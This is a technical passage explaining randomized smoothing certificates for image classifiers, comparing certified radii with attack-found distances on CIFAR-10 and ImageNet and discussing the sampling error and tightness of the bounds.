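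The radius is measured in L2 and gives little protection against the usual L-infinity budgets. A certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10. At 1.75, Sun and colleagues certify 8.83% of images. The best adversarially trained network mentioned earlier had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same 8-level budget, though without a guarantee.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, no matter how clever the attacker is. Across 10,000 certified images, that means up to about ten wrong certificates on average.

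### Between the certificate and the attack

Apart from sampling errors, a certified radius is a lower bound on the adversarial distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If both are computed for the same smoothed classifier, the true distance lies between them. A boundary that is hard for attacks to find can't inflate the lower bound, because the certificate doesn't use gradients or search for adversarial examples.

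In the interval example, class A gets 68% of the votes at the centre, which certifies a radius of 0.48. The true distance to the boundary is 0.93, nearly twice as far. The certified radius is smaller because the theorem has to hold even if all the lost votes lie on one side, whereas here they are split between the two.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* tests how far the true distance to the boundary exceeds the certified radius R, using ImageNet with σ = 0.25. For each correctly labelled image with a certified radius, a PGD attack searched for a change that would fool the smoothed classifier. It succeeded within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. The true distance is therefore between R and 2R for about half the images. For the other 47%, the attack didn't show whether the distance is below 2R.

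A better attack would probably narrow the range. This one took 20 steps, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. Its objective was to increase the average loss, which is not the same as changing the winner of the vote. Cohen and colleagues say they did not set out to build an effective attack on smoothing.

Raising the lower end is harder because it requires more information about f than the probabilities of the top two classes. Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from those probabilities alone, since some classifier with the same probabilities changes its label just beyond R.

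Certified accuracy gives a similar range for a whole test set, even without an attack, because robust accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy or higher than clean accuracy. For Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, the vote's robust accuracy is between 71.1% and 82.8% at a radius of 0.5, and between 29.5% and 60.0% at 2.0, apart from sampling error.
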